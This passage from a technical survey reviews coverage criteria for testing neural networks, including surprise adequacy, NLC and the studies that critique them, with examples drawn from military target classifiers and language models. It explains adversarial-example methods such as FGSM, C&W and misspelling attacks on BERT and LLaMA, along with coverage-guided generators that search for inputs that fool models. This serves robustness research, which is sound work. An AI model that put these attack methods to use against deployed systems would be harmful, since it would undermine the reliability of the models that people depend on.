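The list of neuron outputs for one input is its activation trace, written α(x) below. (This α has nothing to do with the setting in NPC.) The density-based score asks how crowded the training traces are around the new one. A standard statistical method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell-shaped hill K over the trace of each training input xᵢ and averages their heights at the new point:

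$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x_i \in T} K\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x).$$

T is either all the training inputs or only those that the network assigns to the same class. A low density gives a high score. To keep the calculation manageable, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use a single layer and drop neurons whose outputs barely vary.

The distance-based score works only for classifiers. Suppose the network labels a new image "tank". The tester finds the training image with the nearest trace among those the network also labels "tank", and calls the distance a. Starting from that training image, the tester then finds the nearest one with any other label, at distance b. The score is

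$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{a}{b}.$$

If the nearest known tank is 2 units from the image and 8 units from the nearest non-tank, the score is 0.25, so the image looks like a familiar tank. A score of 2 would mean that the image is twice as far from the nearest known tank as that tank is from the nearest non-tank.

The scores respond to unusual inputs. On small colour photographs, a detector built on the scores separated adversarial examples from ordinary images with an area under the ROC curve of up to 94.5%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained and tested each detector on examples from the same attack, which makes the task easier. A low score does not mean the network's answer is correct. If a lorry produces a trace in the middle of those from the training tanks, the network will classify it as a tank and the distance-based score will be low.

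To turn the scores into a coverage criterion, the tester picks an upper bound U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test:

$$\mathrm{SC}(X) = \frac{\text{buckets containing the score of some test in } X}{n}.$$

The upper bound U is arbitrary, and it changes the measured coverage. Suppose four tests score 0.25, 0.35, 0.9 and 1.5, and every bucket is 0.2 wide. With U = 1, the tests cover two of five buckets, or 40%. With U = 2, they cover three of ten, or 30%. With U = 4, they cover three of twenty, or 15%.

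Kim, Feldt and Yoo acknowledge that an input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising. A photograph of a traffic sign would be surprising to an animal classifier, but there is little reason to test the classifier on it. Somebody therefore has to choose an upper bound for relevant surprise, because the formula does not set one. For their comparison, Xie and colleagues set the bound at 2,000 for the density-based score and 2.0 for the distance-based one, with 1,000 buckets each. Since each input has only one score, filling 1,000 buckets takes at least 1,000 tests. But a single test fills a bucket, even if many different situations produce the same score.

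Yuan and colleagues found that one type of adversarial example added no coverage under the density-based formula, apparently because some calculations produced infinite numbers. An infinite score is above any bound, so it falls into no bucket.

The distance-based score can also be slow to calculate because it compares every test with every training trace. Yuan and colleagues measured 432.5 seconds for 10,000 small photographs, compared with 2.3 seconds for NC. On ImageNet, which has a million training images, one test set took more than 12 hours. A military that buys a target classifier without its training data could not calculate either score.

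### Measuring spread instead of counting

Yuan and colleagues gave up counting neurons or buckets altogether. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), appeared at a software engineering conference in 2023. They argue that the neurons in a layer process an image jointly, so nobody should treat a neuron like a separate statement in a program, and that dividing outputs into "on" and "off" discards most of the information. They list eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

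1. It describes neuron outputs as continuous numbers.
2. It captures correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It takes into account where those outputs are dense and where they are sparse.
5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. It works with matrix operations, which modern hardware performs quickly.
7. Updating it after a new test is cheap.
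8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

NLC's designers judge that it meets all eight requirements and that none of twelve earlier criteria meets them all. They also wrote the requirements, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. None of the eight concerns when testers can stop.

NLC starts from the variance of each neuron's output, which is large when different tests produce very different outputs. For two neurons i and j in the same layer, it uses the covariance, which measures whether their outputs rise and fall together:

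$$\mathrm{cov}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big].$$

Here o is a neuron's output and E is the average over the tests. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. NLC adds up the absolute values for all pairs in a layer, divides by the number of pairs, and sums over the layers. If layer l has m_l neurons, then

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(i,j)|.$$

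The three tests that gave five different coverage figures in the previous section give that layer an NLC of about 6.0. This number has no meaning on its own. If an engineer doubles all the weights and biases of a hidden ReLU layer and halves the weights that lead out of it, the network still gives exactly the same answer to every input, but the layer's NLC quadruples.

The strongest evidence for NLC comes from a test that compared varied images with near-duplicates. Yuan and colleagues added random noise to 100 photographs to make 10,000 slightly different copies. They then measured how much these copies, and 10,000 real test photographs, each added to the coverage already reached by the training data. For ResNet50, k-multisection coverage with ten sections rose by 8.9 percentage points with the real photographs and by 40.0 with the noisy copies. NLC rose by 1.03 with the real photographs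 and by 0.05 with the copies. Noisy copies of a hundred tank pictures show no new terrain or weather, so NLC's ranking of the two sets is clearly more useful for testing a target classifier.

### The objections to NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, created surprise adequacy, which did poorly in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, but readers can check their main objection by hand.

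Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The average is 0 and the variance is 100. Now add two tests with outputs of +5 and −5:

$$\frac{10^2 + (-10)^2 + 5^2 + (-5)^2}{4} = 62.5.$$

The larger test set contains every test in the smaller one, yet its score is lower. Yuan and colleagues noticed that variance can fall, so they update the value only when a new test raises it. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with ±10 come first, the score is 100, and the tests with ±5 leave it unchanged. If the tests with ±5 come first, the score is 25, and the other two raise it to only 62.5.

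Kim, Humbatova and colleagues measured the effect of order by calculating NLC 20 times for each of three image classifiers, shuffling the test images each time. On ImageNet, the lowest value was between 7.46% and 10.42% below the highest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gap was between 0.84% and 4.22%. These differences are modest, and a fixed order would remove them. But a supplier who wanted a better result could try several orders and report the highest score.

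Yuan and colleagues also suggest that a value that has stopped rising indicates that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. The same example shows why this is unsafe. After outputs of +10 and −10, a third output o raises the variance only if

$$\frac{600 + 2o^2}{9} > 100,$$

that is, if it lies more than about 12.2 from zero. The score would stay at 100 while further tests explored the whole range between −10 and +10, and it would also stay at 100 if nobody ever tested that range.

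Adding up the layers causes another problem. In every network that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. A tester could therefore raise NLC considerably by spreading out the final scores, even if the earlier layers contributed hardly anything. A focus on deep layers might be defensible, since they carry the more abstract features, but it is not the formula's purpose. The reviewers recommend a separate figure for each layer.

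Within a layer, the sum also hides which neurons vary together. The reviewers give two covariance matrices for three neurons:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the first matrix, neuron 2 varies with both of its neighbours. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is independent. The absolute values add up to 16 in both, so NLC is the same. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues propose using the determinant instead, a standard measure of the volume that the outputs occupy. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They concede that this would not solve the other problems. It would also add a new one, because one neuron whose output never changes, like those that stayed off in TinyTaxiNet, makes the determinant of its whole layer zero.

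### Which test set is better?

Yuan and colleagues judged each criterion by whether it ranked test sets in the order they assumed was right. For example, they assumed that the original test images should rank above a set of adversarially perturbed images, which they considered poor at revealing faults because the perturbations were too weak to change the network's predictions. NLC was the only criterion that produced this ranking in every case.

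The reviewers checked the assumption with 101 mutants of a network, using seeded defects that imitated common developer mistakes. The original test images detected 44 of the mutants and the perturbed images detected 46. The difference is too small to show that perturbed images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse. Perturbed images lie closer to the point where the network would change its answer, so a small defect may be enough to change it. NLC was therefore credited for matching an order that may have been wrong.

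Their objection to the experiment with noisy copies is weaker. They show that 100 well-chosen images, with noise added, can produce a spread of neuron outputs similar to that of the full set. But this measures the variety of neuron outputs, not of the scenes in the images. A weapon tester needs to know if none of the 100 photographs shows snow, because then none of the copies will either.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues do accept NLC as a guide for tools that generate tests. In an experiment they describe as properly designed, ResNet50 mislabelled 8,716 of 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images when NLC guided the alterations, and 4,730 of 10,000 when the alterations were random. A generator needs only a signal that one candidate is more promising than another, so NLC can guide it even if the maximum NLC value is unknown.

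### What a stopping rule needs

Deciding when to stop is more demanding. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues name three properties that a criterion needs before testers can use it for this purpose. Adding tests must never lower coverage, so if test set Y contains all the tests in X, then

$$f(X) \le f(Y).$$

The result must not depend on the order of the tests. The criterion must also have a known maximum, because otherwise nobody can tell how much testing remains. Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum for NLC, arguing that wrong predictions cannot currently be eliminated, and they advise developers to push the value as high as they can. Pixel values have limits, so each image classifier must have a highest possible NLC, but nobody knows what it is.

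| Criterion | Can adding tests lower it? | Does the order of tests matter? | Known maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign coverage, DeepCT, NPC | no | no | 100%, though some items may be impossible to cover |
| Surprise coverage | no | no | 100% of a range that the tester chose |
| NLC, calculated over all tests at once | yes | no | none |
| NLC, updated only when it rises | no | yes | none |

The older criteria have all three properties because they divide outputs or scores into separate items, which Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid. The reviewers think a continuous measure, perhaps one that calculates a volume, might have the first two, but it would be harder to compute and to read as a percentage.

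The three properties are necessary for a stopping rule, but they are easy to satisfy. If a team plans 10,000 tests, the share it has run never falls, does not depend on the order of the tests and has a maximum of 100%. It would reach 100% even if all 10,000 images showed the same tank.

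## Do test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults?

A coverage figure can help in judging a test set only if sets with higher coverage tend to reveal more faults. Researchers check this by building many test sets, measuring the coverage of each and counting the faults it reveals. They have mostly found little or no connection for criteria that count neurons or ranges of neuron output. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a fault.

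### More inputs, more coverage

Test-set size complicates the comparison for neural networks, as it did for Java programs. The DeepGauge and surprise adequacy studies each added adversarial examples to an equal number of ordinary test inputs and reported that coverage rose. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) objects that this doubles the test set, which might raise coverage on its own.

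One experiment measured k-multisection coverage in ResNet-20 using photographs from CIFAR-10. A set of 5,000 ordinary images reached 58.53% coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83%, slightly less than the 64.50% reached by adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead.

Chen, Yan and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment with test sets of equal size. They used nine networks: six that classify images, two that steer a car and one that recognises spoken words. For each network and each method of altering inputs, they built 500 test sets, each mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They repeated this with sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs, and set size made no obvious difference to the results.

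They compared coverage with the share of adversarial inputs using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues call anything below 0.4 weak. Some of their results for sets of 1,000 inputs:

| Network | How the researchers altered inputs | NC | k-multisection | Strong activation | Density-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
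| LeNet-5 (digits) | FGSM | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | C&W | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | FGSM | −0.34 | −0.33 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | C&W | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | FGSM | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Dave (steering) | blocked patches | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Dave (steering) | changed lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |

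Across 29 combinations of network and alteration, k-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in one and a negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the structural criteria, with at least a moderate correlation in five. According to Chen, Yan and colleagues, the results were poor because adversarial examples produce neuron outputs in much the same regions as ordinary inputs, so counting regions doesn't distinguish the two.

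The type of adversarial example also matters. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the network's error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, c)\big).$$

J is the error that training tries to reduce, and c is the network's label for the original image x. The C&W method, named after Carlini and Wagner, instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label. On ResNet-20, the correlation for strong neuron activation coverage was 0.72 with FGSM and 0.14 with C&W. Chen, Yan and colleagues think FGSM changes the images more, which makes it easier to push neurons above their training range. Both methods try to fool the network, so if they are right, strong activation coverage mostly measures how distorted the images are.

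### Surprise coverage does better, with the right setting

Density-based surprise coverage had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine networks. It failed on the two ImageNet classifiers and on one trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The score compares an input with training inputs of the class the network predicts, and these three networks predict the wrong class for 29% to 35% of ordinary test images. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute the failures to this low accuracy.

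On VGG-16, adversarial examples got higher surprise scores than ordinary images, but their scores were so similar to one another that they fell into a few buckets. Counting buckets discarded information in the scores that a tester could have used to pick out the altered images.

The good results also depend on the upper bound U, above which scores don't count. Chen, Yan and colleagues first set it to the highest score among all test inputs, on the advice of the inventors of surprise adequacy. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the top tenth of scores, correlations for LeNet-5 fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20, they fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. This is probably because many adversarial examples now scored above the bound and filled no bucket, so a test set with more of them had fewer inputs that counted.

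In this experiment, lowering the bound would have reversed the meaning of the coverage figure on some networks. A careful tester would be inclined to lower it, because the bound exists to exclude irrelevant inputs.

### Ordinary inputs alone

For a target classifier, mistakes on ordinary images matter at least as much as mistakes on adversarial ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues therefore also built 500 test sets per network from ordinary inputs alone and compared each set's coverage with its share of wrong predictions.

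None of the 61 correlations across all networks and criteria exceeded 0.20. Of these, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. Even the significant ones mean little, because with 500 test sets a correlation of about 0.09 passes the usual significance test. For density-based surprise coverage on LeNet-5, the correlation with wrong predictions was 0.91 when test sets included C&W adversarial examples and 0.12 when they did not.

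Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small number of mistakes. LeNet-5 classifies 98.68% of digits correctly, so a random set of 1,000 images contains about 13 mistakes. Nearly every such set contains between 6 and 20, which leaves little variation for coverage to predict. VGG-19 gets about 35% of ImageNet photographs wrong, but that share still varies only from about 32% to 38% between random sets. By comparison, the share of adversarial inputs in the mixed sets ranged from 0% to 100%.

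Chen, Gopinath and colleagues found the same statistical problem in studies of Java programs, where test sets that barely differ in the faults they reveal cannot produce a high correlation. The experiment therefore shows that coverage does not help choose between random samples of the same image collection. It is weaker evidence about test sets that people put together in different ways, such as one from a single summer exercise and one from two years in all weathers.

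The team's later journal version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020), draws some positive conclusions and describes structural and non-structural criteria as complementary. The first version contains at least one case that fits this description. On ResNet-50 with C&W examples, the share of wrong predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with k-multisection coverage and 0.02 with density-based surprise coverage. But for the same 500 test sets, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of only 0.24 with the share of adversarial inputs. The two k-multisection correlations differ because not every adversarial input fools the network, and some ordinary inputs produce mistakes.

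### Counting causes instead of mistakes

The number of wrong predictions is a crude measure of how well a test set reveals faults. Suppose one test set reveals 50 mistakes by a target classifier, 48 of them on lorries seen from behind, and another set of the same size reveals five mistakes with five different causes. The second set gives the developers more faults to repair, even though it reveals fewer mistakes.

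In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) try to count the causes of a network's mistakes. They describe each mislabelled image by its visual features and by how the network got it wrong, then group similar mistakes with a clustering algorithm. They count each group as one fault, assuming that similar mistakes have the same cause.

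They used this measure on five networks and four image collections to compare coverage with the diversity of the test images. To describe an image, they run it through VGG-16, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and record the outputs of one of its deeper layers. They do not need the network under test for this. If V is a table with one row per image and one column per feature, their best measure, geometric diversity, is

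$$G = \det\big(V V^{\mathsf{T}}\big).$$

Diversity is the square of the volume that the rows span, where each row holds one image's features. With two features, two very different images might have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives a diversity of 1. If the second image is nearly a copy of the first, with the row (0.9, 0.1), diversity is 0.01. An exact copy gives 0, so the tester has to delete duplicates first. The number of images also cannot exceed the number of features, because the volume would then always be zero.

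Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tried two simpler measures, the standard deviation of the features and one based on file compression. A compressor stores shared parts only once, so it can shrink a set of similar images much more than a set of different ones.

The coverage criteria correlated with neither diversity nor faults in ordinary test images. Geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults and was quicker to calculate than coverage.

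Geometric diversity may owe part of its advantage to how Aghababaeyan and colleagues count faults. They use image features both in measuring a test set's diversity and in grouping mistakes into faults, so the mistakes found by a more diverse set are likely to fall into more groups. This cannot explain why coverage did so badly, but it makes the comparison between the two less fair.

A military customer could calculate geometric diversity without the supplier's weights or training data, which coverage and surprise scores often require. The customer would first have to check that features learned from ordinary photographs also distinguish the relevant images. A network trained only on daylight pictures may produce similar features for a warm tank and a warm lorry in thermal images.

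### Comparing networks instead of test sets

Critics of coverage often cite *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a study of 100 image classifiers. Robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. The researchers trained 25 of the classifiers on digits or on CIFAR-10 photographs, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on each set of adversarial examples to get the other 75.

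They estimated robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates a lower limit on how much an image must change before its label changes, so a higher score is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in the input can grow through the network, so a lower value is better. For a fully connected layer, it is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron. If a neuron has weights of 1, −2 and 3, the sum is 6, so changing each input by at most 0.1 can change the neuron's sum by at most 0.6. In simple networks, multiplying the constants of all layers gives the constant for the network.

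Dong and colleagues measured each network's coverage on the standard test images and used Kendall's τ to test whether it correlated with robustness. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation, also weak, was between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

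This result does not show whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults, because all the digit classifiers ran the same digit images and all the CIFAR-10 classifiers ran the same photographs. The differences in coverage therefore come from the networks, not the tests. The study does undermine the suggestion by Usman and colleagues that developers might prefer whichever network has the higher coverage. On these figures, a buyer who followed that advice would tend, if anything, to pick slightly less robust classifiers.

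In a second analysis, closer to how developers use tests, Dong and colleagues measured how much adding the adversarial examples to the test set raised coverage, and how much retraining on such examples improved the network's robustness. They found no correlation between the two changes, except a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. Fixing the bug behind a failed test usually improves ordinary software, but retraining adjusts all of a network's weights at once and, as Dong and colleagues point out, can produce what is effectively a new network.

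The sample of 100 consists of 25 networks in four versions each, so it is weaker evidence than 100 different networks would be. Results also varied with network design. Some correlations for GoogLeNet, which has wide layers with several parallel parts, had the opposite sign from those for LeNet and VGG.

The study found positive correlations among NC, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and both surprise scores, and between the two criteria that measure outputs outside the training range. A supplier who reports high figures on five criteria may therefore be providing only two pieces of information.

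### Checking a figure without right answers

In all these experiments, testers have to know which answers are wrong. When labels are missing, they can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the answers to related inputs have the expected relationship. For example, an image should get the same label after it is moved one pixel to the left, and testers can check this without knowing what the image shows.

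*Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) reports that some neuron coverage measures correlate with how comprehensive a test set is, a better result than most studies found for faults. But the measures were not robust enough in what the study calls invariability analysis.

NC without scaling can go up even though neither the tests nor the network's behaviour has changed. The rescaling of weights that quadruples NLC without changing any answers would also double a neuron's output from 3 to 6, taking it past a coverage threshold of 5.

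### Language models

Most of this research is on image networks from before 2020. In *Antidote or Placebo* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues repeated the main experiments on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly updates its representation of each token using the others.

Ren and colleagues list models ranging from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training), to a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion, and they found similar results across this range. Most of their detailed results are for BERT (110 million), T5 (220 million) and LLaMA. They tested nothing larger than the LLaMA model, which dates from 2023.

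They chose seven criteria and left out sign-sign coverage, DeepCT and neuron path coverage, mostly because these take too much computation on a transformer. One of the seven is a causal criterion from 2023, which counts the connections between neurons where the tests reveal a dependence.

As with image networks, the researchers had to decide what counts as a neuron. They used the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, each averaged over all tokens in the text. Averaging keeps the calculation manageable, but it can hide local effects. If a misspelt word changes an output by 2 at one token out of 40 and nowhere else, the average changes by only 0.05.

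### Misspellings that mislead and misspellings that don't

In the main experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to wrong answers or merely to unfamiliar text. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. Both copies had small changes to letters or words, but only the changes in the second copy made the model's answers wrong.

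In one example, a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it treat two different questions as equivalent. A person would see two typing errors of the same kind, but only the second exposes a mistake by the model.

The researchers measured how much each altered set added to the coverage of the original texts. Some of the gains, in percentage points:

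| Criterion | Type of model | Altered texts, answer still right | Altered texts, answer now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | like LLaMA | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | like BERT | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | like LLaMA | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Strong neuron activation | like LLaMA | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Strong neuron activation | like BERT | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Neuron boundary | like T5 | 20.8 | 19.9 |

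Ren and colleagues report that texts with wrong answers added an average of 0.32% more coverage than texts with right ones. Elsewhere they give 0.28%, and the values in their table average 0.23 percentage points. The difference is small by all three figures. Harmless misspellings would also have added about 95% of the coverage that the misleading texts added.

The small extra gain is probably real, because it appeared consistently for most criteria across five subsamples. But it may come from the misleading texts containing more alterations, rather than from the errors themselves, because an attack keeps altering a text until the model gets it wrong.

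A few differences were larger than the average. For models like LLaMA, wrong answers added about twice as much NC at a threshold of 0.75 as right ones. For the causal criterion, wrong answers added 0.6 points and right ones 0.1, although the original 5,000 texts had covered only 1.7% of the items. These two results are the strongest indication that any of the seven criteria might respond to errors rather than novelty, but they did not hold for other types of model.

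NLC did worst here. Adding misleading texts lowered it for all three models, in one case from 0.180 to 0.162. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a small made-up numerical example, and it evidently occurs in practice too.

### Coverage does notice variety

The best recent result for coverage comes from the same study. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them. They give the sample size as 100 texts in one place and as 10% of the set, which would be 500, in another. One altered set was the same size as the original and the other was larger. A good measure of variety should rank the original texts first, the larger altered set second and the smaller one last.

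Coverage was highest for the original texts, lower for the larger altered set and lowest for the smaller altered set in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion and model on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarising. Random ranking would produce this order about one time in six. On LLaMA, for example, strong neuron activation coverage was 45.1% for the original texts, 36.4% for the larger altered set and 26.5% for the smaller one. The 5,000 original texts had higher coverage than a larger set of near-copies, so size does not explain the result.

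Most of the failures came from NC with a low threshold, which was already close to 100% on BERT for every set, and from NLC, which gave erratic results. Ren and colleagues borrowed the design from Yuan and colleagues' evaluation of NLC, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues criticise as ad hoc. Here, though, they need to assume that thousands of different texts are more varied than copies of a few hundred, which is fairly safe.

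Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage reflects class balance, which they call "sample fairness". They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from that class, and 5,000 texts from two classes. Coverage rose in that order, as expected, in 30 of 33 cases. On LLaMA, doubling the texts from one class raised strong activation coverage from 29.1% to 32.7%, while 5,000 texts from two classes reached 45.1%.

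Coverage would probably reveal that a test set for a target classifier contains only images of tanks, but counting the labels would be faster. Coverage is more useful when the images are unlabelled, or when the labels do not record the kind of variety that is missing.

### Using the figures to generate tests

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a tool that alters texts in search of adversarial examples. The tool started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones, keeping any that raised coverage as starting points for further changes.

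| Guidance | Adversarial examples among 10,000 texts | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neuron boundary | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Using all three criteria gives an improvement of 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%, or about 29% more adversarial examples. The study's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but no row of the results matches that. NC alone found 15 more adversarial examples than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

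For translation and summarising, the researchers measured how far the altered inputs reduced BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text. Random changes reduced it by 7.11%. Changes guided by all three criteria reduced it by 10.65% but took more than two hours of extra computing. Each method was given the same number of texts but not the same amount of time, so random changes might have caught up if the tool had spent those two hours trying more of them.

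This result is more favourable than an earlier team's finding that a coverage-driven method was less effective, which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) set out to re-examine. It also fits with the weak response to errors in the first experiment. A generator makes thousands of small choices, so the benefit of a signal that is right only slightly more often than chance can add up, but a tester with one finished test set and one coverage figure doesn't get that cumulative benefit.

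### What the studies counted

The studies measured different things, which explains some of their disagreements:

| Study | What stands in for faults | What the researchers compared | Result for structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yan and colleagues, mixed inputs | adversarial inputs, wrong predictions | equal-sized test sets (Spearman) | mostly weak, absent or negative |
| Chen, Yan and colleagues, ordinary inputs | wrong predictions | equal-sized random samples (Spearman) | never above 0.20 |
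| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | groups of similar wrong predictions | subsets of ordinary images (correlation) | none |
| Dong and colleagues | lack of robustness | 100 networks, same tests for each data set (Kendall) | weak or none, partly negative |
| Ren and colleagues | misspelt texts that cause a wrong answer | equal numbers of harmless and misleading texts (paired t-test) | 0.32% more coverage for the misleading ones |

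Coverage is best at revealing faults when the inputs that cause them are unusual, such as FGSM images with every pixel changed, and works poorly when those inputs resemble the rest of the data. A photograph of a tank under camouflage netting may drive many neurons outside their training range and raise coverage even if the classifier labels it correctly. A clear picture of an ordinary lorry may add no coverage even if the classifier mislabels it as a tank, which is the kind of error the tester needs to find.

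Chen, Yan, Dong, Ren and their colleagues did not test any object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as name them. A weapon that searches a landscape for vehicles would need a detector. Results already vary between image classifiers, so findings for or against coverage may not hold for detectors.

### Did the critics count the wrong things?

Supporters of coverage can argue that these studies found no connection because they used poor substitutes for faults. This is a fair criticism of Dong and colleagues, since a fragile network can have an excellent test set, which would reveal its fragility. Raw numbers of wrong predictions also count the same defect many times, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar mistakes and still found no correlation.

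The inventors of the coverage criteria used adversarial examples as their main evidence that coverage works. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call most of these examples unrealistic, and a supporter of coverage might agree and say that it should not be expected to detect them. But if adversarial examples are a poor substitute for faults, supporters lose that evidence and would need to replace it with results on ordinary inputs, where the correlations are weakest.

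An army that can afford to photograph and label 5,000 vehicles wants to know which 5,000 to choose, and comparing test sets of equal size is the right way to find out. Coverage could also be defended on the grounds that holding size fixed removes part of its effect, as Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argued for code, but that matters less here.

The best argument for coverage is that it measures variety, and that varied tests find more faults in the long run. Ren and colleagues found that coverage tracks variety when they compared thousands of different texts with near-copies of a few, or one class with two. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and variety, but they compared subsets of ordinary images, which probably differed much less. Coverage may therefore expose a test set made of copies but be too crude to rank two reasonable ones.

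An experiment to settle whether higher coverage reveals more faults would use ordinary inputs and test sets of equal size, built so that some are clearly more varied than others. The researchers would group the mistakes by cause, then confirm each cause by repairing it and checking that the whole group disappears. Aghababaeyan and colleagues came closest to this by grouping similar mistakes, and in their experiment coverage performed worse than a measure that uses no information from inside the network under test.

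## Does choosing or generating tests to raise coverage make them better?

Coverage is a poor way to judge a finished test set, but testers can also use it earlier, to decide which tests to create or which images to label. Guo and colleagues say this use assumes that tests with higher coverage are more likely to uncover wrong behaviour. Several teams have checked that assumption by running a search with and without coverage.

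### The coverage-guided loop

Most tools that generate tests this way follow the same steps:

1. Start with some seed inputs, such as labelled photographs.
2. Pick one and alter it slightly, for example by darkening or rotating it.
3. Run the altered input through the network and record the neuron outputs.
4. If the answer is wrong, save the input as a failed test.
5. If the input raises the coverage of the whole collection, add it to the seeds.
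6. Repeat until coverage reaches a target or the computing time runs out.

Nobody has to label the altered images, because a slightly darker photograph of a tank still shows a tank. This only works if the alterations are mild. An image darkened to black no longer shows anything, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal a fault.

Once coverage reaches 100%, it also can no longer guide the loop. Two inputs brought the toy network from the earlier sections to 100% neuron coverage (NC), so no further input could raise it, whatever mistakes remained.

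### DeepXplore

DeepXplore, the tool for which Pei and colleagues invented NC, calculates how to alter images instead of choosing alterations at random. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task. When the networks label an image differently, at least one is wrong, so the tool can find mistakes without a human label. It cannot find a mistake that all the networks share.

The tool starts with an image x that every network gives the same label c. It picks one network j at random, along with a neuron n that no test has switched on yet, and alters the image to increase

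$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to label c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms push network j's prediction away from the others', and the third pushes neuron n's output towards its threshold. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

Suppose three classifiers each give a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a tank. With λ₁ = 1, the first two terms are 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker version gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, they become 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, so darkening the photograph moves the classifiers toward disagreement. The tool finds such changes using the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel, and it stops when the labels differ.

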